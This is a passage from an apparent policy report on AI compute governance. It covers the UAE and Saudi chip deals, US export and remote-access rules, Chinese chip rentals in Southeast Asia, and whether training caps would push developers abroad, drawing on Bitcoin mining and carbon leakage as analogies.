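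Neither company seems to have published how many chips it has received. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW online, but 35,000 chips probably wouldn't use that much power. Humain's October plan allows up to 84 MW for around 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 200 MW would power about 64,000. Oracle or other American companies might supply the rest, since they have their own permission to import chips.

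Even the 35,000 licensed GB300s would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, half the estimated total used to train xAI's Grok 4. With 64,000 chips, the two finished buildings could match Grok 4's total in about 100 days.

In July 2026 BIS dropped the licence requirement for some buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the country's government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. BIS also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. Saudi Arabia got nothing comparable, though the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), expects the rule to be the template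 for other Gulf countries.

### The conditions, and which of them are public

The clearest condition on G42 and Core42's licence-free access is that it expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS says otherwise. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule never defines that phrase. It could mean selling most of the shares to Americans, or possibly just setting up a company in Delaware.

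Many of the other terms are known only in outline.

| Condition | What is known | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of Stargate UAE | G42 builds it; OpenAI and Oracle run it | The partners' announcement |
| Share for American companies | About four-fifths of 500,000 chips a year | Press reports; the July rule sets no shares |
| Investment in return | The UAE matches its AI building at home with investment in American data centers | The promise |
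| Chinese equipment and ties | G42 removed Huawei equipment; the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China | The promise, but no published definition of "ties" |
| Security | Audits, physical protection and cybersecurity rules | A general description |
| Reporting on the November 2025 chips | "Rigorous" requirements | Only that they exist |
| End of G42's licence-free access | 6 April 2027 | The full text, in the July rule |

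When the Commerce Department announced the November 2025 approvals, it said BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the security and reporting requirements. So the department announced the approvals before the public, and perhaps the companies, knew the exact requirements.

The UAE describes its side of the security arrangement in more detail. According to Al Otaiba, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, approved organisations that buy regulated American technology must work inside a "Regulated Technology Environment" with physical and cybersecurity protocols and regular audits. G42 wants to add a "common operating picture" that would continuously show American officials where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*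 (2026) says it would use cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits. (Pax Silica is an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, which the UAE joined in January 2026.)

The system would go well beyond checking a chip's location, but it's unclear how much of it exists. A State Department official told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build it. In April the department said the company and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* describes the system in the present tense, as if it were already running.

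BIS also waives the licence only if the company receiving the chips and "all end users" are on the approved list, but it doesn't specify whether a company that rents the chips counts as an end user. If it does, G42 can rent its licence-free chips only to the Emirati government, the eight American companies and its own group; otherwise, G42 can rent them to almost anyone. The second reading is more likely, because BIS has long treated renting a chip as different from receiving one.

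The remote-access rule of November 2026 should limit Chinese tenants in the Gulf as it does elsewhere, but a tenant could still use 222 B300s without a licence. That is less than 1 percent of the chips G42 was cleared to buy, so an honest summary of G42's tenants could easily omit the rental. The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China might forbid such a rental, or it might cover only equipment and partnerships.

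### Evidence that the United States keeps control

To get chips, G42 removed its Huawei equipment in 2024. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion, joined the board and gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies so that G42 could keep buying chips after April. G42 declined to comment. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* argues that each concession has earned G42 only temporary permission.

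A company that could get equivalent chips elsewhere probably wouldn't consider giving up control of itself. G42 looked for suppliers besides Nvidia in 2025, but Reuters' *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (2025) named AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. All three are American, so buying from them would reduce G42's dependence on Nvidia but not on BIS.

American companies may also fill much of the campus. The same report says G42 was negotiating with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI about becoming tenants, and that the talks with Google were furthest along. The US government can give orders to any of these companies at home. None of the Chinese leases with a published chip count is in the Gulf, which suggests that licensing has kept Chinese developers out so far, or at least sent them to places where renting was easier.

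In *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, said that the G42 and Humain deals "sit on government-to-government agreements", by which he meant that they would survive a change of leadership at Nvidia. These agreements also let the US government complain about a data center directly to the people who control it, which it can't easily do with a private landlord in Johor.

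But a US refusal affects only future shipments, and the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working for years unless maintenance became a problem. The threat of refusal is strong now because G42 has a small fraction of the chips it wants, and it will weaken as the data centers fill up.

### Evidence that the hosts gain leverage

The UAE's terms have improved quickly. In October 2025 G42 could not get a licence under the new deal. By July 2026 it could buy chips without one, and the new rule set no maximum for G42 or the eight American companies. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a universal authorisation would have come with a 7 percent cap for a country like the UAE. BIS says the new access will not compromise data center building in the United States, but the new rule contains no ratio or quota to ensure this.

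Physical location also affects US control. A court in Texas can order a search of a data center there, but American investigators need Emirati permission to search one in Abu Dhabi. If Congress limited large training runs, it could apply the limit to OpenAI's work abroad because OpenAI is an American company. Congress would have much less control over a run that G42 organised on its own chips, apart from the conditions attached to those chips.

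At the working group's first meeting, in March 2026, UAE officials said they wanted closer alignment with American technology and standards while keeping the country's right to make its own decisions, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). These aims would conflict if the two governments disagreed about a data center tenant.

Investment gives the UAE a second source of influence. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and says it is ahead of schedule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) says the country reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure when it received the new status. If the US government refuses the UAE chips, it risks losing some of this investment.

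Some of the opposition in Washington concerns this money. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would fully separate from China. But under the July rule, the Commerce Secretary decides which companies can join the UAE's approved list. The Commerce Secretary must consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, but doesn't have to consult the Pentagon.

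Other critics point to the Trump family's business ties to the UAE. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency business, shortly before Trump returned to office. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee count at least ten government actions that have benefited the UAE since the first deal, and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the July rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026).

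Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who described G42's monitoring plan to Congress, rejected the accusation. He said the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway, and that as far as he knew G42 had cut its ties to China. Nobody has made a finding of wrongdoing. The dispute still weakens the argument that the buildouts extend US control, which depends on officials refusing to export chips if the UAE breaks its promises. A president whose family does business with the UAE's national security adviser has a reason to allow the exports anyway, whether or not it ever affects a decision.

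Congress could make refusing a licence depend less on the president, but it has little direct power over licensing decisions. Hancock reports that senior members of both parties wanted to add chip-control bills to the 2026 defence bill.

### What the war did to the projects

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that showed a map of the Stargate UAE site and warned that it was a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

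Construction continued, and Humain said its plans were on schedule. But four people told Reuters that the UAE would probably replace the single 10-square-mile campus with a network of data centers around the country. Officials were considering installing interceptors against drones and missiles, and putting some buildings underground or inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead on the original site with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

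Spreading the campus across several sites would make it harder to destroy but less useful for a single enormous training run. Five 1 GW sites could each still train a very large model, but fifty 100 MW sites would be better suited to answering users' questions and running many smaller jobs, unless the builders paid for exceptionally fast links between them.

The war also helped the UAE get chips. BIS cited the country's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one reason for upgrading its status in July. According to a Wall Street Journal report that TNW describes, Sheikh Tahnoun had approached the White House directly after the fighting started. This is some of the best evidence that the hosts have leverage, but that leverage came from military cooperation, which the UAE could have offered without any data centers.

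The United States now has a stake in defending the campus, because American companies will own or use much of what is inside. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat now at the Middle East Institute, told Reuters that the conflict had been an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. If Gulf states need American air defences to reassure their tenants, they will find it harder to defy American conditions on chips.

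### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most informative document would be the contract governing who may run the largest jobs at Stargate UAE. If G42 can reserve all 64,000 chips for three months to train its own model without anyone's permission, the site gives the UAE close to the computing power used to train Grok 4. If OpenAI and Oracle control the scheduling software and can refuse or stop G42's jobs, the site is much closer to an American data center located abroad. Knowing who owns the chips wouldn't settle this, because the owner and the operator can be different companies.

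The common operating picture would need a similar test. A system that lists chips and their locations would detect smuggling. To detect a forbidden training run, it would have to identify tenants and show how many chips each was using while the run was still in progress. American officials would also need the right to act on what they saw, and no public document gives them a way to stop a run in Abu Dhabi.

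If G42 sells control to American companies by the April 2027 deadline, or loses its licence-free access for failing to, the United States will have used its power over chips to change who owns a foreign company or what it can buy. If BIS extends the access with no real change in ownership, other governments will have good reason to think such deadlines are negotiable. G42 could also meet the wording of the requirement without changing who controls it, by setting up an American holding company that leaves Sheikh Tahnoun in charge.

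The Saudi deals may provide a cleaner comparison, because Humain still needs licences and has less capacity to bargain with. If Humain gets its 600,000 chips on looser conditions than G42 accepted, the host countries are probably negotiating the conditions down. BIS could make that comparison possible by publishing the conditions on both companies' licences, with the security details removed.

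## What Southeast Asian, European and other hosts require and gain

Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects by November 2026, 55 of which were operating, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026). Until that month, companies there could usually buy chips without a government deal, unlike G42. Malaysian law controlled taking American AI chips out of the country but had almost no rules on renting them to foreigners. Norway and Japan didn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips either.

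### Why a country becomes a host

Johor owes much of its growth to Singapore, just across a narrow strait. Singapore has undersea cables, banks and regional headquarters, but little land or spare electricity. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019, and since resuming approvals in 2022 it has rationed how much power they can add. Johor could offer cheaper land and more power near the same engineers and customers. The Indonesian island of Batam, a short ferry ride from Singapore, attracts data centers for similar reasons. Norway is far from China and Singapore, but it has plenty of hydropower and a cool climate.

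Governments also offer tax breaks. Some AI companies in Johor can pay 5 percent corporate tax for up to 15 years under an agreement that Malaysia and Singapore signed in January 2025. Thailand's investment board offers data centers up to eight years without corporate income tax.

Southeast Asia has also gained business for political reasons. Doug Adams, who runs NTT Global Data Centers, told Asia Times that most customers in the region would rather be in Singapore or nearby than in Hong Kong. American companies rerouted undersea cables away from Hong Kong after Washington raised security concerns. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also aren't officially available to consumers there.

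Malaysia has tried to stay open to both the United States and China. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that it approved about RM60 billion of American investment and RM38 billion of Chinese investment across all industries in the first nine months of 2026. Malaysia could therefore lose a lot of investment by favouring either country.

### What the hosts earn

Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of investment in 86 data center and cloud computing projects in those nine months, or 35.2 percent of all the investment it approved. The industry has attracted nearly US$100 billion since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

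These totals are for the whole country, but Johor is its main data center hub. DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS, borrowed about $3.67 billion in October 2026 to expand there, according to *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026). At a rough industry cost of $10 million a megawatt, not counting chips, that would pay for about 370 MW.

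A host country keeps less than the approved investment, because much of the money spent on an AI data center goes to foreign companies for chips. Suppose a 100 MW site uses 3.1 kilowatts per chip, as Humain plans to in Saudi Arabia, and charges the $2.36 per chip-hour that ByteDance seems to have paid in Norway. Its 32,000 chips would earn about $670 million a year. Electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost less than $90 million of that. Most of the rest would go to the owners of the chips and the building, and to their lenders. The host also gets construction work, but a finished data center needs few staff for its size, and a long tax holiday reduces tax revenue.

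The plans may be inflated. Malaysia's 117 projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, almost five times the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may sign up for far more electricity than they need yet in order to lock in the price, since the profit can outweigh the penalty for not using it. The same source thought up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen" under the new American rule.

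Local banks could lose money if the data centers' main customers leave. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, counts $48 billion in syndicated loans to the region's data centers since 2023, of which Southeast Asian banks account for 31 percent, or about $15 billion. DayOne, a data center operator, got 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance. If ByteDance left, DayOne would still owe the money it borrowed for the buildings.

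### What each host asks of a data center

For each country, the table lists the rule that seems closest to covering AI chip rentals. Data centers must also follow ordinary tax, planning and privacy laws.

| Host | Closest rule | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Permit for American AI chips, July 2025 | Chips leaving or passing through the country |
| Singapore | Customs and export law | Goods crossing the border and what companies declare about them |
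| Indonesia | Registration of online and cloud services | The provider's identity |
| Thailand | 2019 law on trade in weapons-related goods | Goods crossing the border |
| Brazil | Conditions for tax relief, September 2025 | At least 10 percent of capacity for the domestic market |
| Japan | Export control law | Sensitive goods and technology leaving the country |
| Norway | Data center registration, since 2025 | The operator's identity and security |
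| United Kingdom | Critical national infrastructure status, since 2024 | Protection from attacks and outages |

Of these rules, only the Brazilian one concerns customers, and it only requires operators to keep some capacity for the domestic market. The Japanese rule is typical of export control law. *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025), a presentation by the trade ministry, METI, describes a list of controlled items and a "catch-all" for unlisted items that might end up in weapons. Like the older American controls, the rule is poorly suited to chips that stay in Osaka while a cloud customer in Shenzhen uses them remotely.

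Britain counts as a host mainly because Nscale is a British company. The chips Nscale rented to ByteDance were in Norway, so British rules on protecting domestic data centers didn't cover them.

Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore went straight to other countries. Singapore therefore matters less to offshore training for its data centers than for its companies, such as Megaspeed and the ByteDance subsidiary that rented in Norway.

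### Whether the hosts are lightly regulated

Critics often say that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia because regulation there is light. CSIS makes this argument in its commentary, warning that patchy oversight of data centers leaves gaps for outsiders to exploit. It notes that the 2024 AI guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. Singapore and Malaysia also rely on guidelines for AI, though Singapore adds a government-backed toolkit for testing AI systems.

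The description is accurate, but it doesn't explain much about offshore training. The voluntary guides cover matters such as fairness and privacy in AI products. Even if they had been compulsory, data centers wouldn't have had to find out who owned their tenants. Europe has much stricter AI law. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but these fall on the developer that offers the model in the EU, not on the data center where it was trained. ByteDance also has data centers in Finland, an EU member.

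The know-your-customer rule that the United States proposed in 2024 was not in force, so an ordinary Chinese cloud customer faced no tougher legal check in Virginia than in Johor, Malaysia.

The claim is stronger as a criticism of how little the hosts knew. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law that would make applicants disclose who would operate a new data center, where it would be and how many GPUs it would bring in. Malaysia had approved more than a hundred projects by then. When reporters asked about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Johari said that if the company had bought the chips for its own data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it.

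### Malaysia's chip permit

Malaysia's main concession before November 2026 was the permit rule of 14 July 2025, which it introduced after American pressure to stop chips from reaching China. The trade ministry (MITI) announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that anyone exporting these chips or moving them through Malaysia needs a Strategic Trade Permit.

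Malaysia's permit requirement for exporting US-origin AI chips is based on a catch-all clause in a 2010 law. The clause requires exporters to give 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item that they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, will be misused. The permit requirement as announced covers all shipments of the chips, but the clause covers only suspicious ones, which could give an exporter grounds to challenge the requirement in court. Adding the chips to Malaysia's list of strategic items would give it a firmer legal basis. According to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations*, the ministry described the requirement as a way to close gaps while it reviewed whether to add the chips to the list. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, lists the requirement as in force with no end date.

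The permit rule may have made smuggling harder, but it did not restrict remote access, because rented chips never leave Malaysia. American law had the same gap.

### Where the hosts gave way and where they resisted

Malaysia's position changed after the United States announced the remote-access rule. On 12 November Johari had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. A week later Reuters reported that Malaysia was investigating it, and Johari said data centers should comply with the American rules.

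On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. Malaysia's investment agency then prepared to advise data centers not to host or serve any of the seven. This goes further than the 2025 permit because it concerns who uses a data center, not just where the chips go. But the advice applies only to named companies, so it wouldn't cover a new company with a different name. The American information was also imperfect. Tan Ai Leng reports that one of the three entities listed under Malaysia turned out to be an Indonesian company with no known business in Malaysia.

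Singapore has cooperated with the United States on chip export controls but does not enforce them itself. *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, as saying, "We do not enforce America's export controls". His government wants a mechanism that would let the United States do its own enforcement. This has a precedent in June 2025, when Singapore let BIS officials inspect Megaspeed's goods and documents there. The prime minister also complained that when Singapore asked the United States for information about the case, "Not all of it was forthcoming."

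Malaysia made a similar complaint. Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips, and asked for shipping documents, saying, "We cannot simply accuse." His ministry also asked American officials how the rule applies when a data center provides services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysian operators need an answer to this question most, since their business is renting to third parties.

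The firmest refusal came from Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, on 1 December. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies be exported only to the United States, but not conditions that kept Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as a response to the new remote-access rule, but that rule is about who uses chips in data centers, and Anwar was talking about factories and investment. His speech shows that Malaysia won't shut out Chinese investors, but not that it would help a Chinese tenant evade an American licence.

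The evidence on Indonesia is thinner. An article that the Chinese business site Huxiu reposted from a WeChat account says the Indonesian government promised to carry out the American rule.

None of these governments can do much to maintain its chip supply if the United States refuses a licence. But they can decide how much to help American investigators, and BIS would find it hard to replace Singapore's company records and Malaysia's import records.

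### Whether the demand moves to another country

Drafts of the American rule reportedly listed Norway and South Africa as well as the five countries that the final version singles out (Digi.no, *Norge på liste over land som kan rammes av nye amerikanske KI-restriksjoner*, 2026). BIS left those two out of the final version. Saudi Arabia and Vietnam were on an earlier list.

Companies with no Chinese tenants now have a reason to build in Norway instead of Malaysia. Large Chinese tenants have much less reason to move there, since the limit on serving them applies everywhere. Garcia Herrero notes that Chinese deals in Japan are already under review and that ByteDance's data centers in Finland could also be affected. Chinese companies that want to stay within the law could spread small rentals across many countries. Others might look for countries where company ownership is hard to trace, whatever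 the local AI law says.

People in the industry expect customers to find ways around the limits. "Water always finds the level playing field," Gary Wojtaszek, a director of GDS, told Asia Times early in 2026. Wojtaszek also sits on DayOne's board, so he has an interest in customers believing this. Still, some DayOne tenants could easily switch countries without changing landlords, because the company has sites in Singapore, Johor, Batam, Bangkok, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Finland.

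The best early evidence points more to data centers seeking new customers for their chips than to Chinese customers moving to other countries. Data centers in Asia are trying to sell capacity meant for Chinese companies to buyers in the United States and Western Europe, according to Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing power. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that the rent of a B300 fell 7 percent on the company's index, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. In Shenzhen, meanwhile, a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market.

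Both prices are what we would expect if the rule were working. But the rent figures come from one start-up's index and cover less than four weeks, and Jain wouldn't name any buyers or sellers. The start-up would also benefit if more data centers were looking for customers. Even after the fall, the rent was 58 percent higher than a year earlier, so most of these chips should find other users.

Nobody knows exactly how many tenants might have to move. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of the data center capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is over 45 percent. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share across the four countries would be 63 percent. These figures count Chinese-owned buildings as well as Chinese tenants, and they cover all kinds of data centers, so they give little indication of how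 many AI chips Chinese companies rent there.

A move would also take time. Tenants can't take rented chips with them, and new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to supply-chain sources in a Taiwanese newspaper that Stan cites. If a provider in Norway or Japan ordered chips for a former Johor tenant the day the rule took effect, they would arrive between late May and late August 2027. Comparing those countries' server imports with Malaysia's next summer should therefore be a much better way to tell whether demand has moved than relying on reports from the rule's first three weeks.

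## Whether a cap at home would move a country's own developers abroad

No country seems to cap the size of its own developers' training runs, so nobody has seen how developers would respond. The Chinese companies renting in Johor are a poor guide because a foreign government denied them chips. Bitcoin mining after China banned it in 2021 and carbon emissions under carbon pricing are more useful comparisons, because in both cases governments limited an activity at home and some of it moved elsewhere. They suggest that a lot of training would move abroad if a cap covered only data centers at home, and much less would if it also covered what a developer does abroad.

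### The nearest things to a cap

Governments mostly use the size of a training run to decide which developers have extra duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ operations as the usual standard for additional scrutiny, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer can exceed either figure if it meets the duties. The paper argues for such thresholds on the grounds that they burden very few companies, since only a few can do runs this large, and only once or twice a year. For a cap, having so few companies is a weakness, because if only five could exceed it and one moves abroad, the government has lost a fifth of the developers it wanted to limit.

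Proposals for real caps exist, such as the treaty that MIRI drafted, but no government has adopted one.

Some American states and towns have stopped data center construction. In July 2026, New York announced the first statewide pause on new AI data centers, for up to a year (Chu, 2026, *New York becomes first state to freeze new AI data centers*). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, although governors and state lawmakers elsewhere hesitated to follow New York (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). States are also less eager to attract data centers. Of 473 recent bills, 11 percent offered new or larger incentives, down from 32 percent of 308 bills in an earlier count (Bernard, 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*).

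These pauses limit construction but not training. A developer in New York can still use the state's existing data centers or rent chips in Texas. Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that the industry fears New York will embolden Democrats in other states. If enough states stopped construction, American developers would have to look abroad for new capacity even without a cap on training. If a government later imposed a cap, some of the computing would already be abroad.

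### What a developer gains and loses by leaving

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites, and disputes, OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will send AI development to places with minimal oversight. Applied to a cap, the argument is that a capped developer couldn't train the largest models, so a foreign rival with no cap would train a better one. Customers, investors and researchers would then go to the rival, and the capped developer would move abroad before it lost too many of them.

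This assumes that larger training runs still make noticeably better models, that some other country has enough chips and power, and that the cap doesn't apply to the developer there.

Emigrating is also the most expensive way to get around a cap. Suppose a government caps runs at 10²⁶ operations and a developer wants to do one of 5 × 10²⁶, about the size of Grok 4's. Renting 100,000 B200s abroad for the 64 days this would take would cost $364 million at the rate ByteDance seems to have paid in Norway. The developer would have spent about as much at home, so if foreign chips cost 20 percent more, renting them would add about $73 million. Moving the company could easily cost more. Paying 500 researchers $500,000 each to emigrate would come to $250 million, and some would refuse. The company would also still owe money on its data center and power contracts at home.

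So a developer would probably try renting abroad first, with its staff at home. It would move its headquarters only if the cap applied to home companies everywhere and would stop applying once the company was foreign. In either case it goes if

gain from the larger model > extra cost of computing abroad + cost of moving staff and contracts + expected penalties and lost sales at home

Developers trying to avoid a cap at home would have few places to go. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) divides the world into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips only for running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Most countries that would never impose a cap have nowhere to do a large training run.

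A cap is much more likely to drive developers out of a small country than out of the United States. A capped British developer could move its training to America, which has more computing power than any other country and where its engineers already speak the language. An American developer has worse options. The Gulf's new data centers depend on chips licensed by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and China has less computing power than the United States and no ready supply of Nvidia's best chips. BIS could also refuse chips to any country that let American developers exceed the cap there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* similarly proposes making access to the latest chips conditional on taking part in a regulatory scheme. The remote-access rule of November 2026 does neither, so it would not stop OpenAI from renting 100,000 chips in Norway.

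In reply to OpenAI, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* says that China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, including security assessments and content reviews before release. It adds that some analysts in China think these rules slow Chinese companies more than Western ones. This is a good answer to the claim that China has no AI rules, but a weaker one to arguments about caps, because a content review doesn't limit how many chips a developer uses.

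Researchers who favour regulating computing power also see this risk. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues warn that developers and cloud providers might relocate, or move only their workloads abroad, and recommend that countries harmonise their rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the problem "regulatory flight" and leaves open which measures it would affect most.

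### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that make trillions of guesses a second at a numerical puzzle, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. The network's hashrate is the total number of guesses per second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses. China, then the country with the most Bitcoin mining, banned it in June 2021.

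The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group, estimates where Bitcoin mining takes place. It uses data on where members of mining pools connect from. Mining pools are groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the winnings. In 2021 the four participating pools covered about 37 percent of the Bitcoin network (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*).

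| Share of hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | About 0 | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The first three columns are Cambridge's figures. The last column is from the mining company Luxor (Philpot, 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*), which uses a different method.

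The Bitcoin network's computing power recovered quickly. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts its low point at 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had reached 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s.

These figures allow a rough estimate of leakage. If the network stood at about 194 EH/s before the ban, China's 46 percent share was about 89 EH/s and the rest of the world had 105. In January 2022, China had about 40 and the rest of the world had 148. China therefore lost about 50 EH/s while the rest of the world gained 43, which would put leakage at almost 90 percent.

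But some of that growth would have happened without the ban. China's share had been falling since September 2019, when it was 75.5 percent, and American miners were adding about 2 EH/s a month in the first half of 2021. If they had continued at that pace, they would have added 19 of the 43 EH/s anyway, and leakage would be about 50 percent.

Some of the computing probably never left China. Reported mining there fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September, 22 percent of the world total. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. They think it more likely that many miners had kept going all along, using virtual private networks to hide their location, and had stopped hiding it by September. If so, the summer figures for other countries include machines that were still in China.

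Covert Bitcoin mining has continued in China despite the 2021 ban. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reports that the country had recovered to 14 percent of the network's computing power by October 2025, and credits cheap electricity and a data center boom in some provinces. Luxor puts China's computing power in mid-2026 at about 115 EH/s, which is more guesses per second than before the ban, although on much more efficient machines.

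A country that welcomes displaced computing may not stay welcoming. Cryptocurrency mining in Kazakhstan peaked in October 2021, four months after China's ban on mining. Repeated power cuts followed, and the government raised taxes on miners and began to crack down on unregistered ones. A developer that moved a 100-megawatt training cluster to a country with a weak grid could face the same problem.

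Bitcoin mining is easier to move and hide than AI training. A miner can put its machines in shipping containers and plug them in wherever power is cheap. The machines work independently, so a hundred small sites are as good as one big one, while a large training run needs thousands of chips wired closely together. A miner also has few staff and can sell its bitcoins anywhere, while an AI developer depends on researchers and paying customers.

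The lower the cap, the easier it would be for a developer to hide a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 140 B200s for 90 days, and the chips draw around 140 kilowatts. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 71,000 B200s for the same time, and they draw 71 megawatts. A very low cap would therefore have much the same enforcement problem as the mining ban, while a high one would be difficult to break secretly at home.

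AI training is in some ways easier to move than cryptocurrency mining. China's miners had to ship or sell their machines, but an AI developer can leave its chips where they are and rent others abroad. China also banned mining entirely, whereas a developer under a cap can keep its smaller runs and its customers at home and send only the largest runs abroad. This costs the developer less than leaving would, but defeats the purpose of the cap just as well.

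### Carbon leakage

Climate economists have studied leakage for much longer. When one country makes its steel companies pay for carbon dioxide, foreign steel companies that don't pay may sell more, or the domestic ones may build their next plant abroad. Economists calculate the leakage ratio as for chips, with emissions in place of computing power.

Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Leakage was typically between 5 and 25 percent, with a mean of 14. Many of the models also included a border adjustment, which charges imports for the carbon released in making them. With it, leakage was typically between −5 and 15 percent, with a mean of 6. Leakage is negative when emissions abroad fall too. They found that border adjustments cut leakage by 6 percentage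 points with everything else held constant.

A newer review, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola's *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (2026), found higher and more varied modelled leakage, from −8 to 90 percent with a mean of 27. Border charges and subsidies tied to output cut leakage by about 9 percentage points. It also fell by almost 5 points for each extra 10 percent of the world's emissions that the scheme covered. In one model in the review, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined the EU's effort.

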